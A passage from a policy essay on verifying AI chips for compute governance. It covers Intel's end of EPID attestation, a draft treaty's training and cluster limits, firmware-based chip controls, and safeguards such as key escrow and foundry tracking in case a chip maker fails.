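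Intel limited access to the developers' version of the service in September 2024 and discontinued every version on 2 April 2025. Its *End of Life Announcement* told users to move to other methods before that date. Intel explained that many of the processors that used the service had passed the end of their servicing period, and that newer ones supported only a different method, called DCAP.

A design change had split the installed base years earlier. According to Intel, its third-generation Xeon Scalable server chips supported only the new method, so the old service could not verify them. Intel said in 2022 that it had dropped EPID, the old method, from these chips mainly because data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Processors that supported only EPID could still compute after April 2025, but Intel no longer ran a service that could verify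 them.

The new method also has an expiry date for each product. Intel stops checking a processor for security flaws once its servicing period ends, and at the next major security revision the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result. This timing is awkward for a chip-tracking scheme, because older chips are the most likely to be sold second-hand and go missing.

Intel also has to keep up with smaller tasks, such as renewing certificates. One certificate behind its newer method was valid for seven years, until 21 May 2025. Kimura, an engineer at the software company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether a new one would arrive in time, because his company's system checked expiry dates strictly. A moderator replied that Intel had issued it that day. Without it, strict systems like Datachain's would have started rejecting sound machines once the old certificate expired.

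Intel has also kept changing the newer service. Company moderator Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* that two old versions of the interface to Intel's certificate service would end in April 2026, six months later than planned. Intel also expected to stop updating the Windows versions of its attestation software by the end of 2026 but keep the Linux versions.

Intel is a large company that stayed in business, gave notice and offered replacements, and its commercial users could buy newer servers. An inspector who relied on EPID to monitor 50,000 old processors in another country could not have made their owner replace them, and a bankrupt chip designer would probably give no notice and offer no replacement. More hopefully, Intel's customers pushed it towards a method they could run more independently, so the market can reward designs that depend less on their maker.

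### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and his co-authors is the most detailed treaty proposal of this kind. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for those above 10²². Models trained before the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10²² threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

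For this reason, the draft would require states to put every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents in a monitored facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed each limit, with computing power measured by 16-bit speed.

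| Chip | To exceed the computing limit | To exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| H20 | 107 | 14 |
| RTX 5090 | 76 | 41 |
| Rubin | 4 | 5 |

The rule's two tests make it more robust than American export controls were in 2023. Those controls allowed the H20, but its large memory would count against it under this rule. A chip with little memory and fast arithmetic would fail the other test.

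The table also shows two difficulties. First, four Rubin chips would need monitoring, and they are much easier to hide than 17 H100s. Second, the draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and other hardware that people can repurpose for AI, so international inspectors might have to visit a gaming café with 41 of the newest cards. The drafters expect the limit to affect few hobbyists because 16 H100s cost about $500,000, but 41 gaming cards cost about $100,000 at August 2025 prices.

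The draft assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need many specialised chips, that few factories can make them, and that inspectors can tell training a model from running one. It aims to stop hardware from changing by restricting research into better AI chips, better ways of making them and training across scattered sites. It would also restrict research into more efficient training. Without that restriction, the cluster limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years, even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress.

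A ban on better chips would keep the definitions accurate for longer, but it would be hard to enforce. The drafters estimate that the main hardware companies employ about a million people, and suggest monitoring the companies instead. The ban would probably also put some vendors out of business. A start-up that raises money to design a faster chip would have nothing to sell, and even Nvidia's customers would lose most of their reason to replace its products. Inspectors would then need sales records from companies that had closed. The draft already plans to collect records from chip start-ups and server makers as well as large designers, and doing so on the treaty's first day would solve much of this problem.

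A state that builds its own chips to replace foreign ones threatens the treaty less than it threatens export controls, at least if that state has joined. China would be a founding member with one of the two seats on the council, so Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories would come under the same monitoring as Nvidia's and TSMC's. A country outside the treaty that built its own chip industry would be a serious problem, so sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval, even between members.

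### How the treaty would change with the hardware

The treaty's technical body would propose new definitions and limits as technology changed. In an urgent case, its director could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the scope of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In principle, this would be much faster than the US government's process, which took more than a year each time to correct its chip thresholds.

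The United States and China could each veto a permanent change. If a new Chinese chip fell outside the definition, China could use its veto to let the emergency rule expire. The veto also stops either side from relaxing the limits alone. Members would hold a wider review every three years, though the drafters say the interval may need to be shorter.

Scher and his co-authors accept that the technology for remote checks is immature. Until it improves, they would rely on inspectors, cameras and, where nothing else gives enough assurance, switching the chips off. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that giving inspectors more access can often replace missing technology. This is a convincing reply to the problem of vendor exit, because a camera in a data centre works whether or not the chip's designer still exists. But this access is politically difficult, since both countries would have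 to open facilities they now keep secret.

### Chip security in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues propose chip controls for a narrower purpose, mainly to keep advanced hardware from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the major powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips stayed there. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips, so that owners could not claim to have scrapped them and then sell them.

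New firmware would add checks to chips already in use. A chip could verify its location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless it regularly received a signed authorisation from its provider. The plan assumes that AI capability depends closely on computing power, that a few companies make the best chips and that large data centres hold most of them. It also assumes that features such as those in the H100 are secure enough to adapt.

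Updating firmware would be much quicker than waiting for new hardware, but Scher and his co-authors point out that owners could decline the update. A licence could make updates a condition of sale for new chips. For old chips, officials would first have to find the owners, and people who bought smuggled chips are unlikely to come forward. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect perfect security and would accept reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. That standard is reasonable for a plan aimed at small groups but much too weak for a treaty that 1,000 hidden chips could defeat.

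The plan would adapt through agency rules and firmware updates, without negotiations between rivals, so it could be revised quickly while the chip maker cooperates. If the maker closes, the authorisations stop too, and the plan, like any other on-chip check, must either lock out lawful owners or let the chips run unchecked. Hendrycks and colleagues list adapting verification measures among the open-ended problems that need continuing work.

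### Safeguards against losing a maker

Key escrow is the most direct safeguard. Before selling its first chip, a company would deposit copies of its signing keys, firmware source code and tools with an independent body, which could use them if the company failed or abandoned the product. A second copy gives thieves another target, but splitting the key would reduce that risk. If five institutions each held a part and any three could sign together, a thief would have to steal three parts, and signing would still be possible if two were lost.

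An escrow body would also need engineers who could use what it held, since stored code is of little use if nobody has compiled it in six years. Regulators could require the body to practice each year by building and signing an update and installing it on a few test chips. They could also charge each maker a fee per chip in advance, so that money for maintenance would remain if the maker went bankrupt.

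Common standards would make on-chip checks cheaper to maintain. If chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei all produced statements in the same format, one team could maintain the checking software for all of them, and a new start-up's chips would not need a separate system. But one flaw could then affect every chip at once. Standards also would not settle who controls the keys. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a check that only a company from the other country could update. The quorum that Petrie and colleagues propose could meet both countries' objections, but no one has built a system for several governments to share such keys.

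Regulators could place some controls at foundries, which usually stay in business longer than their customers. TSMC has a record of the processors it makes for each designer, and packaging plants could add counts of finished chips to it. A government could forbid foundries and packaging plants from handling a design unless its designer had joined the escrow scheme. That rule would cover a start-up before its first sale, and the production counts would remain available if the start-up failed. The draft treaty would also begin monitoring when the chips and their high-bandwidth memory are made, and would halt production at any plant where inspectors could not track the output.

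Controls at TSMC alone would not be enough, because designers also use other foundries, such as SMIC and GlobalFoundries, and some would switch to them unless every foundry followed the same rules. Foundry controls also don't affect chips already sold, and a foundry rarely knows which data centre its processors will end up in. Inspectors could use a foundry's count to learn that 10,000 chips are missing, but they would still have to find them.
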